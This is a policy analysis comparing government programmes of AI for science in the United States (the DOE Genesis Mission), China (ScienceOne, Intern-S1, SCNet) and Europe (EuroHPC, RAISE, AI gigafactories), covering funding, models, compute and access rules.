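Even the targets are not always firm. DOE promises in its slides to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by "up to 10 percent", which could mean almost no improvement, while IFP's summary of the same challenge gives the target as at least 10%.

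The laboratories have well-measured results, but the best of them, such as the forecast of the 2022 ignition shot and the rainfall maps from ORBIT-2, came before the mission. The examples laboratory directors gave at the July summit were still plans or early work. Savannah River hopes that a better model of the gases released when nuclear waste is turned into glass will let the process run longer without stopping. Oak Ridge is using simulations and AI to design fusion power plants, but no commercial fusion plant exists to compare the designs with.

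Better evidence should be available in 2027. Each of the smaller Phase I projects must measure whether AI improves a particular piece of research, and DOE decides after six months, or nine with an extension, whether the team may compete for a larger award. The design is sensible, but the teams supply the measurements themselves, and a good result can qualify them to compete for far more money.

Gil has set a much higher goal for the whole mission, 50 to 100 breakthroughs comparable to AlphaFold within three to five years. Brookhaven began collecting protein structures in 1971, and about 50 years later the Protein Data Bank held 200,000 of them. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on these and predicted the structures of 200 million proteins. This history suggests that Gil's goal is far too optimistic, because AlphaFold needed a large, clean and public set of answers that took half a century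 to collect, and few fields have anything like it. AlphaFold is also an example of a division of labour that recurs throughout the Genesis Mission, in which the government provides the data and a company builds the model.

### The 26 challenges

IFP groups DOE's 26 challenges roughly as follows.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 8 | Particle physics, quantum algorithms, new materials, water prediction |
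| Lower costs | 7 | Reactors, fusion, the power grid, nuclear clean-up |
| National security | 6 | Detecting nuclear threats, producing weapons, securing critical minerals |
| Manufacturing | 3 | Biotechnology, microelectronics |
| Data centres | 1 | Testing new technology and connecting it to the grid |
| Old records | 1 | Digitising eight decades of nuclear research |

IFP says that there are too many challenges and that they come largely from projects the laboratories already had. The nuclear energy challenge builds on Idaho's digital twins of reactors, and the grid challenge builds on modelling at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. DOE's own announcements support this. MOAT, a project on running particle accelerators, was on DOE's March list of work that had already started, and a successor called MOAT-Core won one of the large awards in October.

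Choosing challenges this way lets work begin at once, because the laboratories already have the data and the staff, and it gives every laboratory a share. But nobody will be able to say with much confidence what the mission added. If Idaho's digital twins speed up a reactor project in 2029, they might have done so without an executive order.

The March call for proposals only partly matched the list of 26 challenges, as IFP complained, but the mismatch has a fairly innocent explanation. Seventeen of the call's 21 topics came from the list, and the other four were needs that many projects share, such as cybersecurity and translating old scientific code. Most of the nine missing challenges concern nuclear weapons, materials or sites, and NNSA is handling the security-focused ones separately. The civilian and military parts of the mission therefore share a platform and a list of goals, but not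 a funding competition.

Spreading the money thinly is the more serious problem. IFP notes that the Janelia Research Campus, a private institute with a budget of about $100 million a year, has decided to focus entirely on using AI to understand the brain of one tiny fish. DOE's first 278 projects will share around $300 million, mostly over nine months to three years. IFP would rather DOE concentrate on work that only a government can do well, such as basic science, classified research and planning the national grid. In July, DOE and the White House instead raised the number of challenges to 33 and brought in more than a dozen other agencies.

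### Company models and company money

In December 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) announced agreements with 24 organisations, including five leading developers of general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). Most of the others make chips, rent out computing or build AI for science. The agreements are memorandums of understanding, which normally commit neither side to spend anything. Some of the signatories had only answered a request for information. DOE promised that the mission's products would not depend on a single company's technology.

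Some companies' models were in the laboratories before the Genesis Mission began. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. Anthropic's Claude is available to thousands of employees at Livermore. Under the mission, research teams that win awards also get models and software from industry partners through the platform. These facts show who has access to the models, but not how much research the models do or how well they do it.

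The companies have also pledged funding and services. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which outside organisations join the mission. The sum covered computing credits, access to models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding, but DOE did not say how much of each. Microsoft's $60 million pledge, for example, included no cash that a laboratory could spend elsewhere. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that it consisted of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support.

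In October the White House announced $2.4 billion in commitments from 11 companies. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes all of it as AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million. The new total may include some or all of July's $800 million, so adding the two sums could count some commitments twice.

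On paper the $2.4 billion is about three times what DOE has offered in its three main rounds of Genesis awards, but its real value is harder to judge. A credit is worth its list price to a scientist who would have bought the service anyway, and much less to one who would have spent the money on something else. It also costs the company less than its face value, especially if the computers would otherwise be idle. Nvidia and AMD account for more than 60% of the total, and both sell chips to the same laboratories. The companies are offering the credits partly so that scientists learn to work with their products.

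IFP says consortium members can also expect access to DOE's data, expertise and facilities in return. It supports the arrangement as long as publicly funded scientists learn from it, and warns against simply handing data and know-how to industry.

### Models the laboratories build themselves

The laboratories train many models of their own, and almost every one is built for a single field. DOE's March slides list ten projects that were already under way. Fusion-FM is a foundation model for fusion devices that use magnets, SYNAPS-I analyses images from X-ray and neutron sources, MAIQMag studies quantum magnets, and GRID-UNI is building agents for the power grid. Companies have little reason to make models like these, because the data is held in government laboratories and the market is small.

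Of the laboratories' own models, AuroraGPT comes closest to being general-purpose. Argonne started the project to train language models on scientific text and data, using Aurora, its largest supercomputer. A model that can read papers and write code across many sciences is hard to call domain AI, even if its makers intend it only for scientists. But DOE does not include AuroraGPT among its ten projects, and the platform's designers plan to rely on commercial models for general tasks.

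IFP thinks this is mostly right. Industry has led even in scientific AI, so IFP advises DOE to support a new model only when it adds something, for example because anyone can download it, it uses knowledge that only the laboratories have, or scientists learn from building it. That argument works well while companies are willing to supply their best models, but it is weaker as a plan for a country that might lose access to them.

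### Why federal pages write "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The change covers agencies' websites, letters, reports and policy documents, but not the text of laws, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Because of the new term, readers of DOE's recent announcements could easily think the laboratories are building something far more powerful than this platform.

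The White House says it changed the name because today's systems far exceed what people had in mind when the older term came into use. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the change as an effort to rebrand the technology while others were calling for limits on its development. Both explanations can be true. Trump said in December that AI "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it.

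The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that federal law already gives artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set, including spam filters. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, so a narrower meaning may follow.

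The laboratories seem to have switched from "AI" to "SI" by replacing the term in existing text. An earlier page from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility describes Lux as an "AI+HPC" supercomputer (HPC stands for high-performance computing), and a later version of nearly the same text has "SI+HPC". Idaho's slides describe the platform as an "AI-driven discovery system", while the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* has the same sentence with "SI-driven". The replacement is incomplete. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in DOE's October announcement still had "AI" in their names or descriptions.

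The label therefore does not show what any of these systems can do. Congressman Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve it for frontier models that are close to superintelligence in the usual sense. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

### Domain AI with general-purpose agents

The models that the laboratories train for the Genesis Mission are mainly domain AI. The mission's projects deal with plasmas, enzymes, magnets and power lines. A chatbot cannot replace, for example, a surrogate model trained on thousands of fusion simulations, and IFP concludes from the challenge descriptions that off-the-shelf language models will not be enough for the projects.

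Reasoning models and agents, however, are central to the American Science Cloud and are supposed to do the work around those models. This includes writing and translating code, planning experiments, starting simulations and training the surrogates. These are general-purpose tasks, and companies make the models that do them best. As the agents improve, they will probably take over more of the work, including some of the choices about which domain model to build.

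Gil also wants to use the new computers to customise frontier models for science, so that they become as good at physics, chemistry and biology as they are at programming. Solstice would give the laboratories ten times as many GPUs as Lux for this work. A frontier model with extra training in chemistry can still write software and do AI research, perhaps better than before, so this part of the mission fits worst with the idea of scientific AI as a separate and harmless category.

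## China's state programmes of AI for science

Gil's plan to customise frontier models for science closely resembles the work of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. The laboratory trains general-purpose language models further on scientific data and publishes the resulting models for anyone to download. Chinese policy encourages such releases. It also aims to make the country self-sufficient in the chips, software and data used to build them, so foreign scientists can probably get the models far more easily than the data or the computing time.

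### From a research programme to the Five-Year Plan

Chinese officials call the use of AI at any stage of research "AI for Science", or AI4S. Goodrich (2026), in *Inside China’s “AI for Science” Strategy*, credits the mathematician E Weinan with coining the term in 2018. Scientists led the field at first, and government bodies later built a bureaucracy around it.

The Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, launched a national programme in March 2023. *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled* (Li, 2023) lists mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy among its subjects, along with more applied work on drugs, genes, breeding and new materials. Goodrich writes that the ministry's leadership helps research institutes get access to AI resources that would otherwise stay with technology companies. The University of Marburg's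 *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes the foundation's individual awards as relatively modest, with many going to generative AI for fusion and biomanufacturing.

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, made science the first of six areas in its "AI Plus" policy. The policy document, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), calls for large scientific models, smarter research facilities and "high-quality open and shared scientific datasets". It sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but none for science, which will make it hard to tell whether the science part is working.

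China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on March 12, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In Euclera's English translation, the passage on AI for science is close to the one from August. The plan's more important additions are that national laboratories are to become the "pillar" of a coordinated system for major state research tasks, and that the government wants high-performance Chinese AI chips and encourages researchers to explore routes to general AI.

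A five-year plan sets priorities and leaves most of the details to ministries, provinces and cities. For example, the Beijing government's *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* includes plans for autonomous laboratories and lists six fields for early applications, including high-energy physics, materials and quantum technology. The Chinese programme looks politically safer than one that rests on an American executive order, because several levels of government are committed to it until at least 2028.

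### What the state is paying for

The most detailed official document is *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*, a call for proposals from the New Generation AI National Science and Technology Major Project Office. It covers two years of work and up to 43 projects.

| Task | Projects | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents for nine fields, such as chemistry, drug discovery and earth science | Up to 18 | 95% success on tasks, research efficiency up by at least 200%, 30,000 users, five scientific breakthroughs |
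| Tools for cleaning data, and data sets made with them | 10, one for each discipline | At least a 10% improvement in a scientific model's results |
| Data collection at major research facilities | Up to 10 | Normally at least 1 petabyte (a million gigabytes) a year from each project |
| Storage system for scientific data | 1 | A place in the top 20 of a world ranking |
| Common programming framework | 1 | Support for at least three types of Chinese hardware |
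| Tools that find and correct false scientific statements by AI | 3, in competition | Detection of at least 90% of fake citations |

The agent projects have the most ambitious targets. Their developers have two years to raise efficiency by 200%, which means that researchers would get three times as much done. DOE gave itself a decade to double productivity. But the call defines neither efficiency nor a breakthrough, and applicants have an incentive to choose tasks on which 95% success is easy. It is also unclear whether each project has to deliver five breakthroughs. If so, 18 projects would have to produce 90 of them in two years, which is unrealistic.

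The requirements for shared infrastructure are more believable. Teams must connect their agents, data and tools to common platforms, which together would closely resemble the American Science and Security Platform. The call also favours open-source release and the use of Chinese technology, which are compatible because a team can publish its code and still run it on Chinese chips.

The major project's general aims also include wider use of AI in national defence, although the six tasks in this call are civilian.

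The call gives no total budget, but it requires each project to raise at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan from the central government, so the central grant covers at most a fifth of the cost. The other money could come from companies, universities or local governments. The partners in an approved project at Xiamen University include three other universities, the robot maker AGIBOT and the vaccine maker Wantai, according to FJSEN's *XMU Leads National AI Mega-Project to Build World-Class Embodied Scientific Intelligence Platform* (2026). Comparing China's central grants with the Genesis awards would therefore leave out most of the Chinese spending. Adding the matching funds in full might also be misleading, because some partners will presumably count work they had already planned.

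Fusion is one of the fields where China uses AI most. According to Goodrich, state-backed fusion companies have received roughly $4 billion over two years, and a ministry programme has budgeted over $160 million for research that includes AI control of plasma. Neither figure is broken down into AI and other spending, such as magnets and buildings.

### ScienceOne and the Chinese Academy of Sciences

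The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is a state body with research institutes across the country. In slides from August 2025, it compared existing scientific AI, which has separate models for each discipline, to scattered small workshops, and argued that a shared platform would better support interdisciplinary research (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025). The opening slide names 12 CAS institutes and centres, in fields including automation and zoology.

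The first version of that platform, ScienceOne, came out in July 2025 and could interpret waveforms, spectra and physical fields as well as scientific literature, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Unveils the ScienceOne AI Model to Accelerate Scientific Research* (2025). Soon afterwards, Science & Technology Review's *AI+科学技术让发现提速、转化提效、方法可证* (2025) reported that the system connected 90 petabytes of data, 170 million papers and more than 300 research tools. These figures cover what ScienceOne can access, which may be much more than it was trained on, since a model can look up a paper without having trained on it.

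By April 2026 the academy had added eight domain models, for subjects from mathematics to biology, and the number of tools had passed 2,000. Xinhua's *Chinese Academy of Sciences Unveils AI Model System for Scientific Research* (2026) reports that more than 50 of the academy's institutes were using the system. The July version was trained on 8 million examples of scientific reasoning covering more than 200 tasks. Xinhua's *China Launches Upgraded ScienceOne Omni Scientific Foundation Model* (2026) adds that supercomputers simulate molecules to produce further training data, and that researchers can build their own specialised models and agents on top of it.

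There is little evidence of how well these systems work. Xinhua lists uses such as reconstructing the airflow around high-speed trains, identifying spectra, finding new materials and forecasting conditions at sea. It mentions leading benchmark results on scientific images but gives no scores, and neither article states the size of the main model. Use by 50 institutes is stronger evidence, though an institute may adopt a system because its parent organisation built it.

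Outsiders can download parts of the ScienceOne family. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *S1-Omni-Image*, which interprets, creates and edits scientific images, is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The *S1-Omni* (2026) page there links to a public model and a data sample with 10,000 entries, judging by its name. If the sample comes from the 8 million reasoning examples, the academy has published about one in 800 of them.

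### Intern-S1 and the case for general models

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a model with 241 billion parameters. The model uses only 28 billion of them at a time because it sends each token (a word or fragment of a word) to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The laboratory started with Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on another 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them from scientific data.

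That much scientific text was hard to find. Only about 2% of the web data the team started with was relevant to the fields it wanted, and AI filters raised that share to over 50%. The team also converted large numbers of PDFs, many of them full of equations that ordinary software misreads.

Scientific notation also caused a problem, because an ordinary language model begins with the same internal representation for the letter C whether it stands for carbon in a molecular formula, a base in DNA or an answer in a multiple-choice test. Intern-S1 first detects the type of each string and then applies a separate vocabulary for that type, which also lets it represent molecular formulas in far fewer tokens. After pretraining, the laboratory trained the model by trial and error on more than 1,000 kinds of task.

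The extra text training took about 8 × 10^23 operations, based on the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. That is slightly less than the limit of 10^24 that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023. Alibaba's original training of Qwen3 would add to this total.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a successor with a trillion parameters. The team increased the model's number of experts and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens, including about 270 billion from scientific images with detailed captions. The model handles over 100 specialised tasks in chemistry, materials, life sciences and earth sciences, and can plan and carry out research steps as an agent.

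The laboratory claims that a large enough general model, trained on many subjects together, can beat specialised models in their own fields, even with similar training data. If this holds widely, scientists will increasingly want general-purpose models, and a policy that restricts them while leaving domain AI free will be harder to defend. The claim probably holds best for problems that people can express as text or simple images, such as how to synthesise a molecule, and less well for climate maps or fusion plasma.

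Intern-S1 beat leading closed American models on several scientific tests, including planning chemical syntheses and predicting the stability of crystals, but these comparisons are out of date. The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, and all three companies have since released much stronger ones.

The laboratory describes Intern-S1 as a step towards AGI and calls its wider programme "AGI for Science". Li and Xu report in *上海AI实验室发布“AGI4S珠穆朗玛计划”* that the programme will combine the Intern models with linked computing centres, a scientific database and automated experiments. A treaty exception for "scientific AI" could therefore protect a state laboratory that is openly working on AGI.

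Other Chinese laboratories continue to build AI for specific scientific fields. Goodrich describes a centre in Hefei that works on digital twins of tokamaks, like the one for SPARC. Researchers in Chengdu reportedly used AI-enhanced simulations to cut the preparation time for an experiment on the Huanliu-3 tokamak from several days to half an hour. Another group built SteelBERT, a language model that predicts the strength of a steel from a written description of how it was made.

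Goodrich also cites a European Commission study that puts China ahead of the United States and the European Union in the volume, novelty and impact of AI-driven research. The state systems described here can hardly have contributed much to that lead, because the Commission published the study in 2025, the year ScienceOne and Intern-S1 first appeared.

### The supercomputing network and its agent

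China's national supercomputing network, SCNet, links more than 30 computing centres. On December 23, 2025, it launched an AI agent that accepts instructions in ordinary language. The agent splits a research task into steps, reserves computing time, starts the simulations, analyses the output and writes a report. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Launches Scientific-Computing Agent for Supercomputing Network* (2025) reports that the agent supports nearly 100 uses and that work which used to take a day now takes about an hour. The agent presumably saves most of this time in setting up and interpreting the simulations, because it does not shorten the underlying calculations.

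The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, presents the agent as a rival to the month-old Genesis Mission, and Genesis as Washington's answer to "AI Plus". The dates don't support either claim very well. SCNet began in 2023 and could hardly have built such an agent in a month, while the American laboratories had been planning something like Genesis since 2022. Both governments seem to have reached similar ideas mostly on their own, though each now uses the other's programme as a reason to move faster.

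According to the article, such an agent could leak personal data or expose information about weapons. These are sensible worries about any AI with access to government computers, but the uses the article lists for this agent are in materials science, biotechnology and industry.

Chinese commentators have responded unofficially to Genesis. Fudan University's *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (2026) attributes "extraordinary strategic weight" to the executive order. A commentary in China-US Focus argues that Washington is wrong to compare Genesis to the Manhattan Project, because that project solved a specific engineering problem, while progress in AI is spread across many groups and is hard to plan centrally. The argument has some force, but it applies equally to China, which is building its own central platforms for data, agents and computing.

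In July 2026 SCNet began a six-month programme that invites universities, companies and independent developers to contribute agents and models (Yicai Global, 2026).

### Chips

A shortage of computing power and dependence on foreign suppliers have long held back scientific AI in China. The state's response is a cluster in Zhengzhou, Henan province, that began operating in April 2026 with 60,000 AI chips from the Chinese company Sugon, twice as many as in February, according to The Star's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months* (2026). The official newspaper Beijing Daily wrote that scientists could now run their most critical work there "no longer subject to external control". The Henan government's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) describes the cluster as the country's largest facility dedicated to AI for science and notes that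 it is connected to SCNet.

Zhengzhou has about six times as many AI chips as Lux at Oak Ridge, but not six times the computing power, because Chinese AI chips have generally been slower than the best American ones. Solstice would have more chips than Zhengzhou.

The early results from Zhengzhou are mainly about scale. Beijing Daily reports a simulation with 41.47 billion atoms and the first simulation of all 86 billion neurons in a human brain. Simulating that many neurons in simplified form is very different from reproducing what a brain does. The drug research may matter more. Changping Laboratory, a national life-science laboratory, made its protein-folding simulations between a thousand and a million times faster, and calculations that took years reportedly now take days.

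Using Chinese chips also creates extra work for programmers, because scientific software often depends on the hardware it was written for and China has several competing chip designs. The 2026 call therefore funds a common programming framework, which should let developers move a program's core code between at least three Chinese systems while changing less than 5% of it. Until the framework works, a scientist may spend months rewriting code that an American colleague can run immediately.

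Chip supply could still become a problem. In April 2026 American lawmakers proposed a bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. China's new Five-Year Plan promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits. The restrictions may slow China down, but they also strengthen the domestic case for a computing system that foreigners cannot switch off. If the government pays for one, it will be reluctant to hand control of it to an international body.

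### Open models, guarded data

Publishing models is official policy in China. The "AI Plus" document supports open-source communities and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source projects. One practical reason is that open models attract users and developers abroad, and another is that foreign sanctions cannot easily stop people from downloading them. For a foreign scientist, a downloaded copy of Intern-S1 is also more dependable than a cloud account, because the laboratory cannot withdraw it.

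Data policy is more cautious. In July 2026 the CAS library and nearly 100 research institutions unveiled the Aocang corpus, a national store of scientific data for AI in all major disciplines. It is named after the largest state granary of the Qin dynasty (China Daily, *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research*, 2026). The call for proposals also requires research facilities to send data it describes as "private" to a national platform. "Open and shared" may therefore often mean that Chinese institutions share data with one another. The Five-Year Plan foresees research data crossing borders, but in a "secure and orderly" way, and calls for data infrastructure that checks users' identities and manages their access.

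It is less clear how far foreign scientists can use China's computers and laboratories. The plan promises to open major research facilities and platforms to scientists around the world, and some institutions already invite them. Fudan University's NovaInspire platform offers models and data to researchers "from home and abroad", according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai university launches AI platform for global scientific collaboration* (2025). The promise may not extend to SCNet, a supercomputing network that the state built partly to escape foreign pressure. The Star describes SCNet's users as more than a thousand government agencies, companies, universities and research institutes, all of them apparently in China.

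On international cooperation, the State Council wants AI treated as "an international public good that benefits humanity". It supports the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI and offers to help poorer countries develop their own AI capabilities. The Five-Year Plan proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as well as a platform for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative (China's overseas infrastructure programme) and an international centre for AI applications. It also invites foreign researchers to work with China on basic scientific problems.

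These offers cover technology, skills, standards and access, and they are worth taking seriously, especially for countries that cannot afford to train large models. But neither document proposes joint management of Chinese models, data or computers, and the Five-Year Plan calls for China's own hardware and software to be "independent" and "controllable".

The design therefore combines open sharing of many finished models with tighter national control over what China needs to make the next ones. This could suit a joint project that left domain AI alone. It would suit a project that monopolised frontier models much less well, because that project would have to stop Chinese laboratories from publishing their strongest general-purpose systems, including those they build for science.

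## European programmes: shared infrastructure and national ambitions

European governments jointly buy some of their largest scientific computers, which a common body owns, while China and the United States keep theirs national. European governments share much less of the research that runs on these machines. About 90% of public research money in the European Union (EU) comes from national budgets, according to the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), so the EU can coordinate scientific AI but cannot direct most of it.

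### How states share a supercomputer

The shared European body is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), whose members are the EU, the participating countries and groups of companies. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU can contribute up to €4.12 billion, and the participating countries together must contribute at least as much.

Under its 2021 founding regulation, EuroHPC buys and owns the large supercomputers that its participating countries share. The EU pays up to half of the purchase and running costs of each machine, and the host country, or a group of countries, pays most or all of the rest. A computing centre in the host country operates the machine. After at least five years, EuroHPC may transfer ownership to that centre, which then pays the machine's remaining value.

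The EU gets a share of each supercomputer's computing time in proportion to what it paid, and researchers from all participating countries can apply for it. The host country allocates its own share under its own rules, and this share can be half the time even on a jointly owned supercomputer. Each country can also veto the use of its contributions for applicants on its own territory if that use conflicts with its strategic priorities.

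JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, is EuroHPC's most powerful machine. It cost about €500 million, including operation. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest. The EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) puts it fifth in the world in November 2026. That ranking is based on high-precision calculation, so it is a poor guide to AI training performance.

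JUPITER has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips, more than twice as many as Lux at Oak Ridge, although JUPITER's chips are older. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run using all of them would take a little over a day to pass the limit of 10^24 operations that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested, and more than three years to reach the 10^27 in Forethought's draft treaty.

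A second machine of this class, Alice Recoque, is due in France in 2027. The country's atomic energy commission will operate it. The commission also designs France's nuclear warheads, but it runs its weapons simulations on separate computers outside EuroHPC. This separates civilian and weapons projects more clearly than in the United States, where they share a platform.

### RAISE

The Commission's strategy of October 2025 starts from the premise that Europe has fallen behind. European researchers published more work using AI than anyone else until 2017, when China and the United States began to overtake them. The EU now has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

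The strategy's main proposal is the Resource for AI Science in Europe, or RAISE. The Commission calls it a virtual institute, meaning it connects existing laboratories and has no large research centre of its own. One part is meant to help scientists in other fields use AI, and another supports basic research on AI.

The pilot has €108 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, for 2026 and 2027. It pays for networks of laboratories, doctoral training, automated laboratories and scientific foundation models. The Science|Business article *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* lists a €30 million call for foundation models in areas such as materials science and climate change. By comparison, a single Genesis Mission call in March 2026 offered $293 million.

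The strategy also includes a pledge of up to €600 million to give scientists and start-ups time on future AI computing centres. Adding this to the budget for the centres would very likely count it twice. The regulation of January 2026 raised Horizon Europe's maximum contribution to EuroHPC by €760 million. Of this, €160 million is for quantum research, and the remaining €600 million exactly matches the strategy's figure.

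In materials science, RAISE is supposed to have laboratories in several countries put their data into common formats, train foundation models on it and test the models' suggestions in autonomous laboratories. According to the Government of Slovenia's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, the pilot network also has to develop a model of cooperation and help write a research agenda. The American Science and Security Platform has much the same components, but one department owns its laboratories and can tell them to connect their systems, whereas RAISE has to persuade laboratories with grants.

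Progress in 2026 was slow. The Commission launched the pilot on November 3, 2025, and planned to set up an academic advisory board by the end of that year. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026) shows that it was still inviting applications between June and September 2026. OpenAIRE's *SCIANCE project kicks off* (2026) describes a project, begun in January, that will test how the secretariat could work in five areas, from physics to the humanities. The call for the first thematic networks closed on April 21, according to HaDEA's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science* (2025).

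The strategy leaves the larger partnership with member states and companies until 2028, when the EU's next long-term budget begins. That pace is normal for a European research programme but slow for AI, and both the Genesis Mission and projects under China's current call for proposals are expected to produce results sooner.

The Commission has also understated its rivals' work on AI for science. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in its research department, told a conference that the United States and China were strong in AI but had no strategy or dedicated actions for AI in science. But China had started a national programme in 2023, and the Commission's own strategy mentions both countries' initiatives.

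RAISE extends beyond domain-specific AI. CORDIS's *Apply AI* describes a call for leading AI research institutions to form the pilot for RAISE's basic-research part, and the strategy's aim is for them to go beyond today's most advanced systems. An exemption for scientific AI could therefore also cover general-purpose research under RAISE, as it could at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already exempts systems and models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. The Commission plans to assess how the exemption works for spin-off companies, which may want to sell a model that began as research.

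### From AI Factories to gigafactories

EuroHPC has 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, a €2.6 billion investment according to EuroHPC JU slides. An AI Factory combines a supercomputer with staff who help researchers and companies prepare data, train models and test them. Thirteen smaller offices, called antennas, extend these services to other places.

The Council's regulation says that even the most advanced AI Factories can develop mainly "middle-range" models. The EU therefore wants up to seven AI gigafactories, which are much larger centres for training and running frontier models. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) gives the funding for each site, and Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum number of chips.

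| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| AI chips at each site when complete | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money for each site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money for each site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The €30 billion in the headlines would consist of €5 billion from the EU, €5 billion from national governments and about €20 billion from private investors. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed only the €1 billion for the first phase, because its other €4 billion depends on a budget that member states have yet to agree.

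Public control over the gigafactories is also weaker than over JUPITER. The EU may pay for up to 17% of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and member states must at least match this. The regulation let EuroHPC either own part of the equipment or buy computing time in advance, and EuroHPC chose to buy time. If the EU and member states each pay 17%, public authorities get about a third of the capacity and the companies can sell the rest.

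Some of those customers may be American. Open Future, which campaigns for public digital infrastructure, notes that the tender allows the largest cloud companies to be early major customers, and that their services there may be exempt from some rules on European control. Admitting them may be unavoidable, since a site costs at least €4 billion to €5 billion and it is unclear whether European demand will fill it. But the EU could end up funding a site used mainly by the companies it wants to depend on less.

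These sites would come much closer to the proposed limits than JUPITER does. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, could reach 10^27 operations in about four months. The regulation also allows the EU to give free computing time to European projects that build open frontier models, provided they make the models widely available to public authorities, scientists and companies in Europe. A monopoly on frontier models would rule out these projects and China's open releases.

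### Which outsiders may take part

The EU has different rules for hosting, owning and using the machines. The rules are strictest about where the machines are located and least strict about who supplies the chips.

| Role | Who qualifies |
|---|---|
| Hosting a EuroHPC supercomputer or gigafactory | EU member states only |
| Leading a gigafactory consortium | Organisations with headquarters in the EU and under the control of EU owners |
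| Joining a gigafactory consortium | Organisations from EuroHPC countries; others if they meet security conditions or their country has an agreement with the EU |
| Using the EU's share of gigafactory time | Users in member states and in countries associated with certain EU funding programmes |
| Supplying gigafactory hardware | Companies from Europe or "likeminded countries" |

The regulation allows the EU to restrict or exclude outsiders that threaten its "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". A public board at each gigafactory must approve any sensitive access agreement with a non-EU organisation. The strategy for science favours international cooperation with trusted partners but warns against unwanted technology transfers and dependence on foreign suppliers in strategic areas.

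The rules are fairly generous to most neighbouring countries. A scientist in a country associated with Horizon Europe could use the EU's share of a gigafactory on the same basic terms as a scientist in an EU country. But the associated country could never host a gigafactory itself, and would have to rely on access that the EU controls.

### What Germany and Britain run themselves

Germany shares JUPITER but decides for itself which models its national laboratories build. In 2024 the Helmholtz Association, whose 18 research centres include Jülich, started a €23 million programme to build scientific foundation models. Early projects include a climate model, a model trained on medical scans, and one that uses images of plankton to study how much carbon the oceans absorb. By comparison, RAISE's call for foundation models offers €30 million for the whole EU.

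All three projects are domain AI, and Helmholtz intends to publish its models and code. Germany therefore chooses the research but shares most of the results. Medical data will probably be the exception, because privacy law limits what hospitals can share even within Germany.

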